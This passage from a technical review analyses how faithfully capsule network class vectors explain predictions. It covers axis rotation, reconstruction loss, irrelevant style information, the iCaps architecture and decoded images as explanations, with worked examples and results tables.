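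Sabour and colleagues trained their network with Adam, so its axes may not be entirely arbitrary. This could partly explain why one coordinate so often controlled width, but Singh did not study capsule networks, and nothing in Adam makes the axes more likely to be ones that people can name. A designer who wants such axes can add a training penalty that depends on the choice of axes, and the iCaps network penalises overlapping concepts.

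The rotation argument does not apply in this form to EM routing, because EM routing measures the spread of the votes separately along each coordinate. Tawalbeh and Oramas found mixed properties there too, so a network can evidently have preferred axes that aren't meaningful.

To help determine whether the coordinates are special in a given network, an experimenter could move the class vector both along its coordinates and in random directions, then ask people who do not know which is which to name the resulting changes. If they named both equally well, there would be no reason to consider the coordinates more meaningful than other directions. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Tawalbeh and Oramas report such a control.

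### Properties along combinations of coordinates

The rotation argument also implies that entangled coordinates are not evidence that the vector lacks information about the object. In the example's rotated network, no single coordinate represents width, but the vector contains exactly as much information about width as it did before the rotation, and the right combination of coordinates recovers it.

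Punjabi and colleagues looked for such combinations on MNIST. They made a series of altered versions of a digit, for example by rotating it up to 45 degrees either way or changing its size by up to 40%. They ran these versions through a capsule network and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the resulting vectors varied most. They then moved the original digit's vector along one of these directions and searched for an input image that would produce the new vector. This search uses the capsule network itself, so the result does not depend on the decoder's reconstruction.

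The images they found changed in size, vertical position or stroke thickness as intended, with some distortion. Rotation worked less well. When they tried to rotate a 2, its tail turned while the top stayed nearly still, which they attribute to a lack of strongly rotated digits in the training images. They conclude that the class vector encodes properties of the object, even if no single coordinate controls them. Their evidence is a few example digits, but it counters the objection that only the decoder gives the vector its meaning.

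### Whether the direction describes the evidence

A good reply to the argument from length is that a class vector's direction and length come from the same votes. The vector is long largely because many of those votes point the same way, so its direction might describe what the votes from the digit's parts have in common.

Suppose only two primary capsules contribute to the capsule for 3 and their votes, after weighting by the couplings, are (2, 1) and (0.4, 0.8). The sum is (2.4, 1.8), with a length of 3. Squashing reduces this length to 0.9 and gives the vector (0.72, 0.54) from the earlier example. Measured along the direction of the sum, the votes contribute 2.2 and 0.8, which add up to the length of 3. If the second vote pointed the opposite way, the sum would be (1.6, 0.2), and its length after squashing would be 0.72.

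On this view, slant can affect the decision even if the network favours no particular slant. A 3 that leans left can score as high as one that leans right, but a 3 whose upper half leans left and whose lower half leans right should score lower, because its parts predict different slants. Shahroudnejad and colleagues illustrate this with a face. Its parts are all present with high probability, but the face capsule's vector is short because the parts' predictions disagree.

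This reply supports a more modest reading of the coordinates. A user could say "the parts agreed that this is a 3 leaning right", but not "it is a 3 because it leans right". Even the modest claim needs more evidence than the class vector, which doesn't show whether the parts agreed, because very different votes can have the same sum. For example, the votes (4, −1) and (−1.6, 2.8) also add up to (2.4, 1.8), although the angle between them is more than 130 degrees.

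For the reply to hold in a real network, an experiment would have to find a direction in the class vector that changes with slant, even on images that were not used to find that direction. If the experimenter then slants whole digits by different amounts, the vector should turn while its length stays roughly constant.

Next, the experimenter would slant the two halves of a digit in opposite directions. The capsule for the correct class should shorten, and its votes should spread out mainly along the direction that encodes slant. If they spread out along other directions instead, the vector may have shortened only because the digit looked odd. The correct capsule would also have to shorten more than the other class capsules, and by enough to change some classifications. Editing the finished class vector cannot replace this test, because any resulting change in length follows from geometry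 and does not show how the network responds to slant in an image.

One observation by Punjabi and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they moved a vector along its first principal component, the digit lost its shape, whereas moving it along the second changed properties such as size. They propose that the first component may reflect the vector's length, and with it the identity of the class, while the others describe the digit's appearance. If so, a user could read a digit's size or thickness from directions that have very little to do with its classification. However, Punjabi and colleagues did not report how the capsule lengths changed as they altered the images.

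## Information in the class capsule that classification does not need

The class capsule of the 2017 network records how thick the pen was and where a handwritten digit sits on the page, although a network can recognise the digit without either. It records them because training includes a penalty for leaving them out. Such content is classification-irrelevant information, which the iCaps network was built to remove. Some of it comes from the decoder, and some comes from votes over parts of the image unrelated to the object.

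### What the reconstruction loss rewards

The decoder's penalty, called the reconstruction loss, is the sum of the squared differences between the redrawn and the original pixels. Sabour and colleagues multiply it by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss, which makes the total loss for one image

sum of the ten margin losses + 0.0005 · Σ (x − x̂)²

where x is the original brightness of a pixel, x̂ is its redrawn brightness, and the sum runs over all 784 pixels. If every redrawn pixel were off by 0.2, the sum would be 31.4 and the penalty about 0.016. The correct capsule would incur the same margin loss if its length were 0.775, which is 0.125 short of the target.

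The reconstruction loss is small, but once all the capsule lengths for an image meet their targets, the margin loss is zero and only the reconstruction loss can still change the network's weights.

This loss mainly rewards information that does not separate the classes. Because the 2017 decoder has separate inputs for each class, the active inputs already identify the digit to draw as, for example, a 3. The 16 values can reduce the loss only by specifying how this 3 differs from other 3s. Sabour and colleagues also shifted the training digits by up to two pixels in each direction, so position varied within every class, and a drawing in the wrong place would have errors along every edge.

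The loss also weights every pixel equally, regardless of its importance for classification. A thicker pen changes the whole outline of a digit, while the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 may cover only a few pixels. Storing stroke thickness can therefore reduce the loss more than storing the gap.

The information the class capsule stores depends on how the images vary. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) repeated the perturbation test on several datasets. On MNIST, coordinates corresponded to stroke thickness, height, width and skew, but on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, they appeared to capture mostly colour. The colour of a house number affects nearly every pixel but does not help distinguish a 4 from a 7.

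### Training with less reconstruction

If the decoder is responsible for this content, weakening the reconstruction loss should remove much of it without ruining the classification. Punjabi and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2020 by training the 2017 network with no reconstruction loss, a weak one, and one 20 times stronger, each with and without routing. The table gives the average error on the test images over five trials.

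| Reconstruction loss | Error without routing | Error with routing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | 0.39% |
| Weak | 0.33% | 0.31% |
| Strong | 0.33% | 0.28% |

Without routing, the reconstruction loss made almost no difference. With routing, the strong version reduced the error by 0.11 percentage points, or about 11 of the 10,000 test images.

The effect on the class vectors was much larger. Punjabi and colleagues ran the test images through each network and used principal component analysis to measure how the variation in the class vectors was spread across directions. In the network with routing and strong reconstruction, the vectors varied in many directions, but as the reconstruction loss was reduced, the variation became concentrated in one or two principal components. Turning routing off had a smaller effect.

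A network without the decoder still classified more than 99.6% of the digits correctly, with vectors that varied in little more than one or two directions. The variation in other directions comes mostly from the reconstruction loss. Punjabi and colleagues consider this wider spread a success because a capsule is supposed to represent many properties of an object. But it also gives someone who wants to know why the network chose a class more information to sort through, which the network could largely do without. However, variance is only a rough measure of information, since a direction with little variance may still decide the classification of a few difficult images.

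Reconstruction can also teach the network information that classification needs. Gu and colleagues trained capsule networks on six million images of overlapping digits, where a correct answer must name both digits. Accuracy was 93.26% with the usual decoder and 90.17% without one. The capsules have to encode which strokes belong to which digit so that the decoder can redraw each digit separately, and this also helps to identify the digits.

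The decoder's benefit is less consistent on other images. Yang, Li and Yu (2021), in *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules*, replaced the standard routing with two new versions and trained each with and without the decoder. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, removing the decoder reduced the first version's error from 7.01% to 6.75% and left the second's practically unchanged, at 6.76% and 6.77%. On MNIST, removing it made no difference to the first version but raised the second's error from 0.32% to 0.44%.

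Yang and colleagues also took class vectors from a network trained without a decoder and fed them to a decoder trained with another network. The decoder drew some of the clothes incorrectly, even though the first network had classified them correctly. The vectors may have lacked the details needed for drawing. But by the rotation argument, two separately trained networks can encode the same details along different axes, so the details may have been present in a form the decoder could not use.

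Hu and Liu (2022), in *β-CapsNet*, kept the decoder and added a penalty to try to limit the information in the class capsule. They derived the penalty from information theory, but after several approximations it reduced to β/2 times the squared length of the correct class's vector. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell as they raised β, while the redrawn images stayed almost as sharp.

If the penalty removed unnecessary detail, we would expect the opposite result. A possible explanation is that penalizing squared length counteracts the margin loss, which lengthens the same vector. If these were the only two terms, the best length for an unmistakable digit would be 1.8/(2 + β), or 0.36 when β is 3, instead of 0.9. But shortening a vector does not erase what it encodes, because the decoder can learn larger weights to compensate. The penalty may therefore have weakened the signal used for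 classification and left the style information almost intact.

### Where compact coordinates come from

Reconstruction affects how the content is arranged as well as how much there is. Gu and colleagues compared four networks on MNIST to find out which components make individual coordinates respond to individual properties:

- The plain network has 160 outputs that feed an ordinary classification layer, and its decoder uses all 160.
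- The grouped network divides the 160 outputs into ten groups of 16. The sum of each group gives the class score, and the decoder receives only the correct class's group.
- The squashed network adds the squashing function and uses the length of each group as its score, which makes it a capsule network without routing.
- The full capsule network adds routing.

The table gives their compactness scores, which are higher when a property affects fewer coordinates.

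| Change to the digit | Plain | Grouped | Squashed | Full capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

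Grouping the outputs and giving the decoder only the correct group raised all six scores. Squashing raised them further, in one case a hundredfold, but routing lowered all of them. Gu and colleagues therefore attribute the meaningful coordinates to the class-conditional decoder and the squashing function, and conclude that routing is harmful here.

The scores are low even in the best case. Under the scoring formula, a property would score 0.3192 if it affected about 11.6 of the 16 coordinates equally, and 0.0464 if it affected about 15.3. All four networks had a decoder, so the comparison does not show whether squashing would have this effect without one. It does show that the coordinates' readable content depends a good deal on a component that takes no part in the decision, and not at all on the routing procedure, which helps make the decision.

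### Votes from irrelevant parts of the image

Unlike MNIST digits, photographs do not have a blank background. The primary capsules cover the whole picture, so those over the sky or a wall also vote. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reducing the dilution*, argue that routing cannot suppress these votes.

They measure the strength of a link as the coupling coefficient times the length of the vote. The vote's length depends on the primary capsule's length and on the matrix that produces the vote. In their trained networks, a primary capsule's matrices for the different classes had similar magnitudes. Because the capsule's coupling coefficients always sum to 1, its total influence on the class capsules is then roughly a constant times its length. If the constant is 1 and the length is 0.6, routing can give 0.06 to each of ten classes or all 0.6 to one class, but the total is 0.6 whether the capsule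 covers a bird or the sky behind it.

Yang and Wang examined the couplings on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. On average, only about 20 of the 1,152 primary capsules had a coupling above 0.15 to any class; an even split would give 0.10. They infer that most of the capsules did not help tell the classes apart. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) likewise report in *REM* that couplings typically have similar values. They remove noisy couplings by pruning, which deletes some of the network's weights.

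An even split of a capsule's couplings is weak evidence that the capsule is irrelevant. With a single round of routing, every coupling stays at 0.10, yet Sabour and colleagues got an error of only 0.29% on MNIST. The votes can carry the relevant information even when the couplings are equal.

Yang and Wang's proposed remedy supports their view more directly. They raised the length of each primary capsule to the sixth power, which reduces a length of 0.9 to 0.53 but a length of 0.5 to only 0.016. In a network with eight kinds of primary capsule, this reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 16.15% to 14.31%. With 64 kinds, the error fell only from 14.24% to 14.11%, although another function that suppresses weak capsules reduced it to 13.72%. Weak capsules evidently increased the error somewhat, at least in the smaller network.

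Irrelevant votes do more harm when they agree. Suppose 1,000 background capsules each contribute a weighted vote of length 0.005 to one class. If the votes all point the same way, they add up to a length of 5, more than enough to make the class capsule longer than 0.9. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.16. Random clutter is therefore less harmful than a background that regularly accompanies one class, such as sky behind aeroplanes.

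Tawalbeh and Oramas give a more favourable account, in which primary capsules with irrelevant features may be active, but routing eventually sends their output to inactive class capsules, so they don't significantly affect the prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the couplings on CIFAR-10. If a primary capsule's largest coupling is 0.15, its other nine average 0.094, so the winning class will usually receive some of its output even when the largest coupling is to another class.

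Sabour and colleagues noticed the problem with backgrounds in 2017. For CIFAR-10, they added a "none-of-the-above" category to the routing because they did not expect ten class capsules to explain everything in a photograph. A primary capsule could then assign part of its coupling to that category, so its couplings to the ten classes could sum to less than 1. They found that this helped, and an ensemble of seven such networks reached an error of 10.6%.

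They nevertheless considered clutter a problem for capsules in general. They thought a capsule network tends to account for everything in an image, so it does better when it can model the clutter than when it can only assign it to an extra category. The backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (2017) suggests that the decoder adds to the difficulty. Flat digits vary mostly by shifting, stretching and rotating, but a photographed object also looks different from each side, so penalizing inaccurate reconstructions may push training in the wrong direction.

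### Irrelevant to the label or unused by the network

"Irrelevant" can mean two things here. Information is irrelevant to the label if, in the images themselves, it does not help predict the class, as with the colour of a house number. Information is unused by the network if changing it would not change the capsule lengths, which is a fact about the network.

Information in a class capsule can be relevant to the label without the network using it to classify. For example, the capsule might encode the small crossbar that some people put on a 7, which helps distinguish it from a 1, but have the same length with or without the crossbar. A network may also rely on something that has no bearing on the label. A slanted 4 is still a 4, yet the 2017 network's accuracy fell to 79% on slightly distorted digits.

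The reconstruction and compactness experiments measure what the vector stores and how it is arranged, but they do not establish which content is unused. To find out whether the network uses stroke thickness, an experimenter would have to thicken the strokes in real images and record how the lengths of all the class capsules change. Tawalbeh and Oramas Mogrovejo (2026), in *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*, find a similar imbalance across the field, where researchers have paid more attention to what capsule networks learn than to justifying their individual predictions.

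### How a style coordinate can change the result

Stored style can affect the decision because every nonzero coordinate adds its square to the capsule's squared length, whatever the coordinate represents.

Suppose one coordinate of the capsule for 3 encodes only stroke thickness and is zero for an average pen. For an unclear digit that could be a 3 or an 8, the other 15 coordinates together have a length of 1 before squashing, and the capsule for 8 has a length of 0.53 after squashing. For a clear 3, the other 15 coordinates have a length of 3 before squashing. The table compares each digit drawn with an average pen and with a thick pen, which sets the thickness coordinate to 0.5.

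| | Squared length before squashing | Final length |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear digit, average pen | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Unclear digit, thick pen | 1.25 | 0.556 |
| Clear 3, average pen | 9.00 | 0.900 |
| Clear 3, thick pen | 9.25 | 0.902 |

The network classifies the unclear digit as an 8 when it is drawn with an average pen and as a 3 when it is drawn with a thick pen, even if thick pens are equally common among 3s and 8s. A very thin pen, at −0.5, would have the same effect as the thick one, because squaring removes the sign. Thickness hardly affects the classification of the clear 3. The thickness values in this example are realistic. After squashing, the thickness coordinate of the unclear digit is about 0.25, which is within the range of −0.28 to 0.3 that Tawalbeh and Oramas measured in the capsule for 3.

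The example assumes that nothing else changes when the pen stroke gets thicker. In a real network, a thicker stroke could also lengthen the capsule for 8 or reduce the other coordinates of the capsule for 3. Training encourages some of this compensation, because the margin loss penalises lengths that vary for no good reason on uncertain images. In networks with EM routing, style cannot affect the score in this particular way, because they store the probability separately from the pose.

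### When irrelevant content harms an explanation

The style information in a class capsule is harmless as long as people use it only to describe the image. For example, someone can sort digits by slant using a coordinate that reliably tracks slant, whether or not the network used that coordinate to recognise the digits.

These coordinates can mislead when they are presented as the reasons for a prediction. Suppose a network labels an X-ray as pneumonia and lists the size of the chest, the brightness of the image and the position of the patient. All three may be accurate, and a doctor may reasonably assume that they contributed to the diagnosis. If they didn't, the doctor is wrong about why the network made the diagnosis and may overlook the one coordinate that did matter.

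An explanation can also mislead by leaving out everything that is irrelevant to the label. If the brightness of the image did lengthen the capsule for pneumonia, a faithful explanation has to include it. A doctor would consider brightness a bad reason, so removing it from the list would make the explanation more plausible and hide the error. The shorter list could be faithful only if the network stopped using brightness.

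## Separating relevant from irrelevant information: the iCaps network

iCaps is a capsule network built so that everything a user reads in the class capsule is relevant to the class. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *iCaps*, make two complaints about ordinary class capsules. Some coordinates represent things that do not help to classify the image, and several coordinates can represent the same concept. Such an overlap can produce contradictory readings. If one coordinate indicates long hair and another indicates short hair, a user cannot tell which to believe.

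iCaps adds a second vector, called the residual vector, to hold information that is irrelevant to the classification. It reconstructs the image from this vector and the class capsule, so the capsule no longer has to record details such as stroke thickness. A separate penalty discourages two coordinates from having the same visible effect.

### One training step

The classifier in iCaps is a version of DeepCaps, the deeper capsule network of Rajasegaran and colleagues. Each class capsule has 4 numbers for digits and 8 for faces, whereas the original DeepCaps used 32 on MNIST. An ordinary convolutional encoder computes the residual vector, which has 8 numbers for digits and 16 for faces. The predicted class still depends only on the lengths of the class capsules, not on the encoder.

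Each training step uses two images with different labels, such as a thick, slanted 3 and a thin, upright 7. For each image, the capsule network produces a class vector c and the encoder produces a residual vector r. A generator then produces one image from each of the four possible pairs of c and r.

| Class vector from | Residual vector from | Intended drawing |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 | The 3 | The original thick, slanted 3 |
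| The 7 | The 7 | The original thin, upright 7 |
| The 3 | The 7 | A thin, upright 3 |
| The 7 | The 3 | A thick, slanted 7 |

A reconstruction loss compares the first two drawings with the original images. The swapped drawings have no originals, so Jung and colleagues add a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and train the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A second classifier, separate from the capsule network, identifies the digit in each drawing. The generator receives only the 12 numbers in c and r, without a label, so those numbers must determine which digit it draws.

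Five further losses determine what goes into each vector:

- The classification loss trains the networks so that the second classifier recognises both drawings made with the 3's class vector as a 3, whichever residual vector the generator used.
- The class-similarity loss is the squared difference between the second classifier's raw scores for those two drawings. If the 7's thin strokes made the 3 less convincing, the scores would differ and the loss would rise.
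- The residual-similarity loss runs the swapped 7 back through the encoder and compares the result with the original residual vector of the 3. If that vector had recorded the lower curve of the 3, the curve would be missing from the 7 and the two vectors would differ.
- The concept loss takes the average class vector of each class, finds the coordinate on which the two averages are closest, and rewards a wider gap there.
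- The contrastive loss uses two drawings that differ in only one coordinate of c. Another discriminator has to identify that coordinate, which is easier if each coordinate has its own visible effect.

For the concept loss, suppose the average vectors are (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.10) for 3s and (−0.2, 0.4, −0.1, 0.05) for 7s. The coordinates differ by 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05, so the loss acts only on the fourth. Applied to many pairs of classes, the loss forces every coordinate to carry some information about the class.

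These losses push class information into c and out of r, but none directly penalises style information in c. The residual-similarity loss comes closest. If both vectors recorded thickness and the generator took it from c, the swapped 7 would be thin, and the encoder would no longer recover the thickness of the 3. But the network could also avoid this penalty by recording thickness only in c. Jung, Lee and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.001 on the two digit datasets, compared with 1 on faces (*Supplementary material for iCaps*).

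The small size of c probably does more to keep style out of it, since each of its few coordinates also has to separate the classes. iCaps has no information penalty like the one in *β-CapsNet*.

### Accuracy on digits and faces

Jung and colleagues tested iCaps on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA, a large set of face photographs. For CelebA, they trained it to predict whether the dataset labels a face as female or male, because several features are relevant to that classification. The table compares the accuracy of iCaps, DeepCaps and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

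| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaps | 99.2% | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepCaps | 99.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 94.5% | 97.7% |

The abstract's claim of explanations with "no performance degradation" is true on CelebA and nearly true on MNIST, but not on SVHN, where the error rises from 2.9% with DeepCaps to 8.0% with iCaps. Background and colour vary most from one digit to the next in SVHN, so a method that separates out such information should have been especially useful there.

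### Predicting the class from the residual vector

Jung and colleagues tested whether class information had leaked into r by training a simple classifier to predict the class from r alone. Lower accuracy means less leakage. They ran the same test on three earlier methods that also divide an image into a class part and a residual part.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-VAE | 17.6% | 43.6% | 79.3% |
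| ML-VAE | 71.7% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| LORD | 9.9% | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| iCaps | 9.9% | 9.9% | 50.1% |
| Chance | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Only iCaps was at chance on all three datasets. Jung and colleagues attribute this to iCaps dropping the earlier methods' assumption that all images of a class share the same class vector. If most men in a dataset wear suits, a suit is evidence that a face belongs to the male class. But a class vector shared by all men cannot record which of them wear one, so that information ends up in the residual vector. In iCaps, the class vector c can differ between two men, so it can record whether each one wears a suit.

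The comparison also favours iCaps because its residual vectors have only 8 or 16 numbers, while LORD's have 128 and Cycle-VAE's have 64 for digits and 512 for faces. A shorter vector has less room for class information. When Jung and colleagues halved the size of c, r contained much more information about the class.

The result is still strong evidence that r contains almost no class information. Jung and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and found that the values in r were unrelated to the class.

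But a clean r only shows that nothing relevant is missing from c. For explaining the decision, this was already fairly certain, because the capsule network compares its class capsules without using r. The original complaint was that class capsules contain irrelevant information. Testing for that would require the opposite experiment, in which a classifier tries to predict irrelevant properties, such as stroke thickness or background colour, from c. The test would have to use images from a single class, since a property like the amount of ink also differs between digits. Jung and colleagues do not report such a test.

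In the swapped drawings, thickness and slant followed r on MNIST, and so did the colours of the digit and background on SVHN. This suggests that c has little control over these properties in the drawings, although the generator might not be using information that c contains.

Other drawings from SVHN suggest that the separation was incomplete. Lowering one coordinate of c to −1 made a circle beside the digit thicker or darker, and changing another altered the pattern beside the digit. Jung and colleagues interpret this as c containing relevant differences within a class that are hard to analyse. A simpler explanation is that c kept some of the background.

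### Which components matter

Jung and colleagues also built up the CelebA network one component at a time. The table gives three measures. The image score (Fréchet Inception Distance) is lower when the generated images are more realistic. Mutual information is how much information the vector carries about the class. The mutual information gap is higher when one coordinate, rather than several, carries the information about a property.

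| Network | Image score | Mutual information with the class | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network and generator | 101.53 | Not reported | Not reported |
| With a discriminator for realism | 87.00 | 0.02 | Not reported |
| With the encoder for r | 87.02 | 0.08 | Not reported |
| With the second classifier | 86.83 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| With the discriminator for overlap | 86.72 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

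Adding a separate encoder for style raised the mutual information only from 0.02 to 0.08. The large increase came with the second classifier, which classifies the swapped drawings. The last component reduced the overlap between concepts, but the gap of 0.20 is still far from the maximum of 1.

The value of 0.02 matters for faithfulness because the basic network in the first row was already highly accurate, as Jung and colleagues note. Yet with only a discriminator added to improve the drawings, the vector contained almost no information about whether the face was female or male. This is possible because the network classifies by the vector's length alone. The added losses make the coordinates informative about the class, but the basic network did not need that information there to classify accurately.

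The concept loss also contributes to this. Without it, some of the eight coordinates were only weakly related to the class. Halving the size of c left only four of the eight concepts but barely changed accuracy on CelebA, so a network can evidently classify these faces about as well without the other four. Doubling the size of c did not reduce accuracy, but it made the concepts harder to recognise. The number of reasons a user sees therefore depends partly on a choice the designers made for readability.

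In another experiment, Jung and colleagues replaced the capsule network with ResNet-18. The concepts became ambiguous or differed between classes, and they attribute this to the lack of the margin loss. Because they changed both the architecture and the loss, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Naming the concepts

iCaps does not receive names for its concepts. Jung and colleagues chose the names themselves by looking at how drawings changed along a coordinate or at test images with similar values. For MNIST, the four names are a big circle, a straight line, a small circle at the bottom, and a change of the upper part of the digit to a line. These are sensible features for telling digits apart.

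However, the rows of drawings cover values from −1 to 1, while the largest absolute value that Jung and colleagues print for four CelebA faces is 0.523. As with the 2017 perturbation test, the most striking drawings may come from vectors that the network never produces.

For CelebA, the eight names are age, hair length, makeup, skin tone, men's bangs, clothes, beard and smiling. The beard coordinate shows why such names need testing. Values near −1 are supposed to indicate a beard, but the seven images with the lowest values included faces that did not fit the concept, although the redrawn versions of those faces seemed to have beards. Jung and colleagues explain that the training separates concepts in the redrawn images, not in the original photographs. They had to look at more images before they could name the coordinate.

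The mismatch can seriously mislead a user who reads "beard" and assumes that the network found a beard in the photograph. The coordinate may instead partly encode "male", which the generator then draws as a beard. The concept loss encourages this, because giving every man a similar beard value, whether or not he has a beard, widens the gap between the class averages. Jung and colleagues turned the loss off for the last 200 to 400 batches of training so that images could have concept values regardless of their class. They do not report how much this corrected the values.

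They also trained the network three times with the same settings and found the concepts generally consistent, though some were a little unclear. They report no measure of this consistency and no study in which other people tried to name the coordinates.

### Age, skin tone and smiling

Three of the concepts reflect imbalances in CelebA. Jung and colleagues found that women outnumbered men by 2 to 1 among the faces labelled "young", 3 to 1 among those labelled "pale skin" and 2 to 1 among those labelled "smiling". In the trained network, women tended to have values on the young side of the age coordinate and men on the older side. Jung and colleagues suggest that iCaps could help detect hidden biases in datasets.

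This result is useful because a smile is a poor reason to classify a face as female. The dataset's labels also confirm the imbalances.

An ordinary classifier trained on CelebA may not rely on differences such as smiling. The concept loss requires all eight coordinates to differ between women and men. Once two coordinates encode beards and makeup, the network has to find other differences for the remaining six, and smiling is one of those available. iCaps may therefore reveal a bias in the data but also rely on it more heavily because of the concept loss. Comparing capsule lengths for smiling and unsmiling photographs of the same people, in networks trained with and without the concept loss, would help show whether the loss increases this reliance.

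### The first face, worked from its coordinates

Jung and colleagues report the eight concept values and a confidence for each of four faces. The first is a woman whom the network correctly classified as female with a confidence of 0.999. They attribute this prediction to her long hair, pale skin, smiling face, and lack of a beard or men's bangs.

The table compares this rationale with each coordinate's share of the vector's squared length. We calculated these shares ourselves from the printed values.

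| Concept | Meaning of a negative value | Printed value | Share of squared length | In the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Smiling | −0.523 | 27.5% | Yes |
| Skin tone | Pale skin | −0.469 | 22.1% | Yes |
| Beard | Beard | 0.408 | 16.7% | Yes |
| Makeup | Heavy makeup | −0.364 | 13.3% | No |
| Men's bangs | Men's bangs | 0.306 | 9.4% | Yes |
| Hair length | Long hair | −0.271 | 7.4% | Yes |
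| Clothes | Suit | 0.175 | 3.1% | No |
| Age | Young | −0.073 | 0.5% | No |

The confidence printed for each face is the length of its printed vector. For one face, the squares of the vector's entries add up to 0.995, so its length is 0.998, which matches the printed confidence of 0.999 within rounding. The lengths for the other three faces are 0.998, 0.335 and 0.087, and their printed confidences are 0.999, 0.335 and 0.087.

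The written rationale does not match the contribution shares. It includes hair length, which contributes 7%, but leaves out makeup, which contributes 13%. Smiling contributes the most, almost four times as much as hair length. A reader who expects long hair to be a main reason for the prediction would find the rationale plausible, even though hair length contributes little.

These shares are less arbitrary than they would be in the 2017 network, where rotating the axes could change them without changing anything else. In iCaps, the concept and contrastive losses both depend on the choice of axes, so training partly determines the axes. But a concept's share of the length does not measure how much the decision depended on that concept.

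DeepCaps uses the same squashing function as the 2017 network, so a final length of 0.998 corresponds to a squared length of about 500 before squashing. If the smiling coordinate were zero before squashing and the couplings stayed the same, the squared length would fall to about 360, but the final length would still be 0.997. Setting all five concepts in the rationale to zero at that stage would still leave a final length of about 0.99. Setting only smiling to zero after squashing would reduce the length to 0.85. In either case, the prediction would change only if the male capsule were longer, and Jung and colleagues do not report its length.

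Reversing the signs of all eight values leaves the confidence at 0.998, because a vector's length doesn't depend on its direction. According to the paper's key, the reversed vector describes an older person with short hair, a beard, men's bangs, a suit, darker skin, no makeup and no smile. The network may never produce such a vector in the female capsule, but if it did, it would still classify the face as female with the same confidence.

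The second face, a correctly classified man, has the opposite sign on all eight coordinates, as expected from the concept loss, which pulls the class averages apart. A person who sees the two rows can easily tell from the signs which is the woman's, although the network does not use the signs to classify the faces.

### Which capsule the table shows

Jung and colleagues do not state whether the printed values come from the capsule of the predicted class or the correct class. The first two faces were classified correctly, so for them the two capsules are the same. The values in the first row must come from the female capsule and those in the second from the male one.

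The network misclassified the other two faces, a woman and a man, with confidences of 0.335 and 0.087. DeepCaps gives its decoder the correct class's capsule in training and the longest capsule in testing. If iCaps does the same, the printed values for the man come from the female capsule, and his male capsule must be even shorter than 0.087. In that case, the network found very little evidence for either class.

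If the table shows the correct class's capsule instead, 0.087 is the length of the capsule for the class the network didn't predict. The female capsule could then have had a length of 0.95. The printed values alone don't show whether the network hardly recognised the face or made a confident error.

Jung and colleagues take the low confidence to be about the classification itself, which fits the predicted class better. They attribute it to the network not finding a strong relevance to any concept. But a vector of length 0.087 cannot have a coordinate larger than 0.087 in size, so every prediction with such a short capsule would receive the same explanation. This explanation restates the low confidence and could not have turned out to be wrong.

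### Testing whether the concepts affect the decision

According to Jung and colleagues, an interpretable classifier's concepts should contain only information relevant to classification, should not overlap, and should be understandable to people. A network could meet all three requirements without using the concepts in the way its explanations suggest. For example, the mutual information results relate each coordinate to the dataset label, but not to the network's decision.

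An experimenter could test the explanation more directly by using the generator to redraw the first face with different values of the smiling coordinate, within the range found in real images, and running each drawing through the capsule network. If smiling matters as the explanation implies, the female capsule should shorten relative to the male one as the smile disappears. The experimenter would also need to check that only the smile changed between drawings, and repeat the test with real photographs, since the beard coordinate shows that the drawings can differ from the originals.

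Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) discuss iCaps, but they tested capsule networks without its additional losses, so their finding of mixed properties does not apply directly to iCaps. *Proto-Caps* (Gallée et al., 2025) addresses the problem of naming concepts after training differently, by having people choose the attributes beforehand and assigning one to each capsule during training.

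## Reconstructed images as explanations

The decoder turns a whole class capsule into a picture that a user can compare with the original image. The picture offers an explanation without anyone having to name what each coordinate represents. After training, the user can choose which capsule to decode. Decoding the capsule for H, for example, redraws the image as an H even if the network predicted another letter.

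The runner-up is often the most informative capsule to decode besides the winner. If the capsules for H and B are almost equally long, decoding each should show how the same strokes could form either letter. Sabour and colleagues did this with the 5 that their network misread, and Quetscher and colleagues used the method to explain how their network ranked images of letters.

### Capsule length and the quality of the drawing

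Quetscher and colleagues trained their EMNIST network for 10 passes through 4,800 images of each letter, then trained the decoder alone for another 20. The reconstruction loss had the same weight as in the 2017 network.

They also examined whether longer capsules produce better reconstructions. For every test image, they decoded the capsule of the correct letter and compared the reconstruction with the original using the structural similarity index, which combines brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Length and similarity were positively correlated for every letter, with coefficients from 0.53 for I to 0.91 for V. A linear relationship with length therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in similarity for I and 83% for V.

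Quetscher and colleagues attribute the low correlation for I to its confusion with L. In 622 of the 800 test images of I, the longest capsule other than I's was L's. Perhaps a single vertical stroke is easy to reconstruct even when the network cannot tell which letter it is, so a fairly short capsule can still produce a good reconstruction.

They take the correlations to support the assumption that a longer vector stores more features and therefore gives a clearer drawing.

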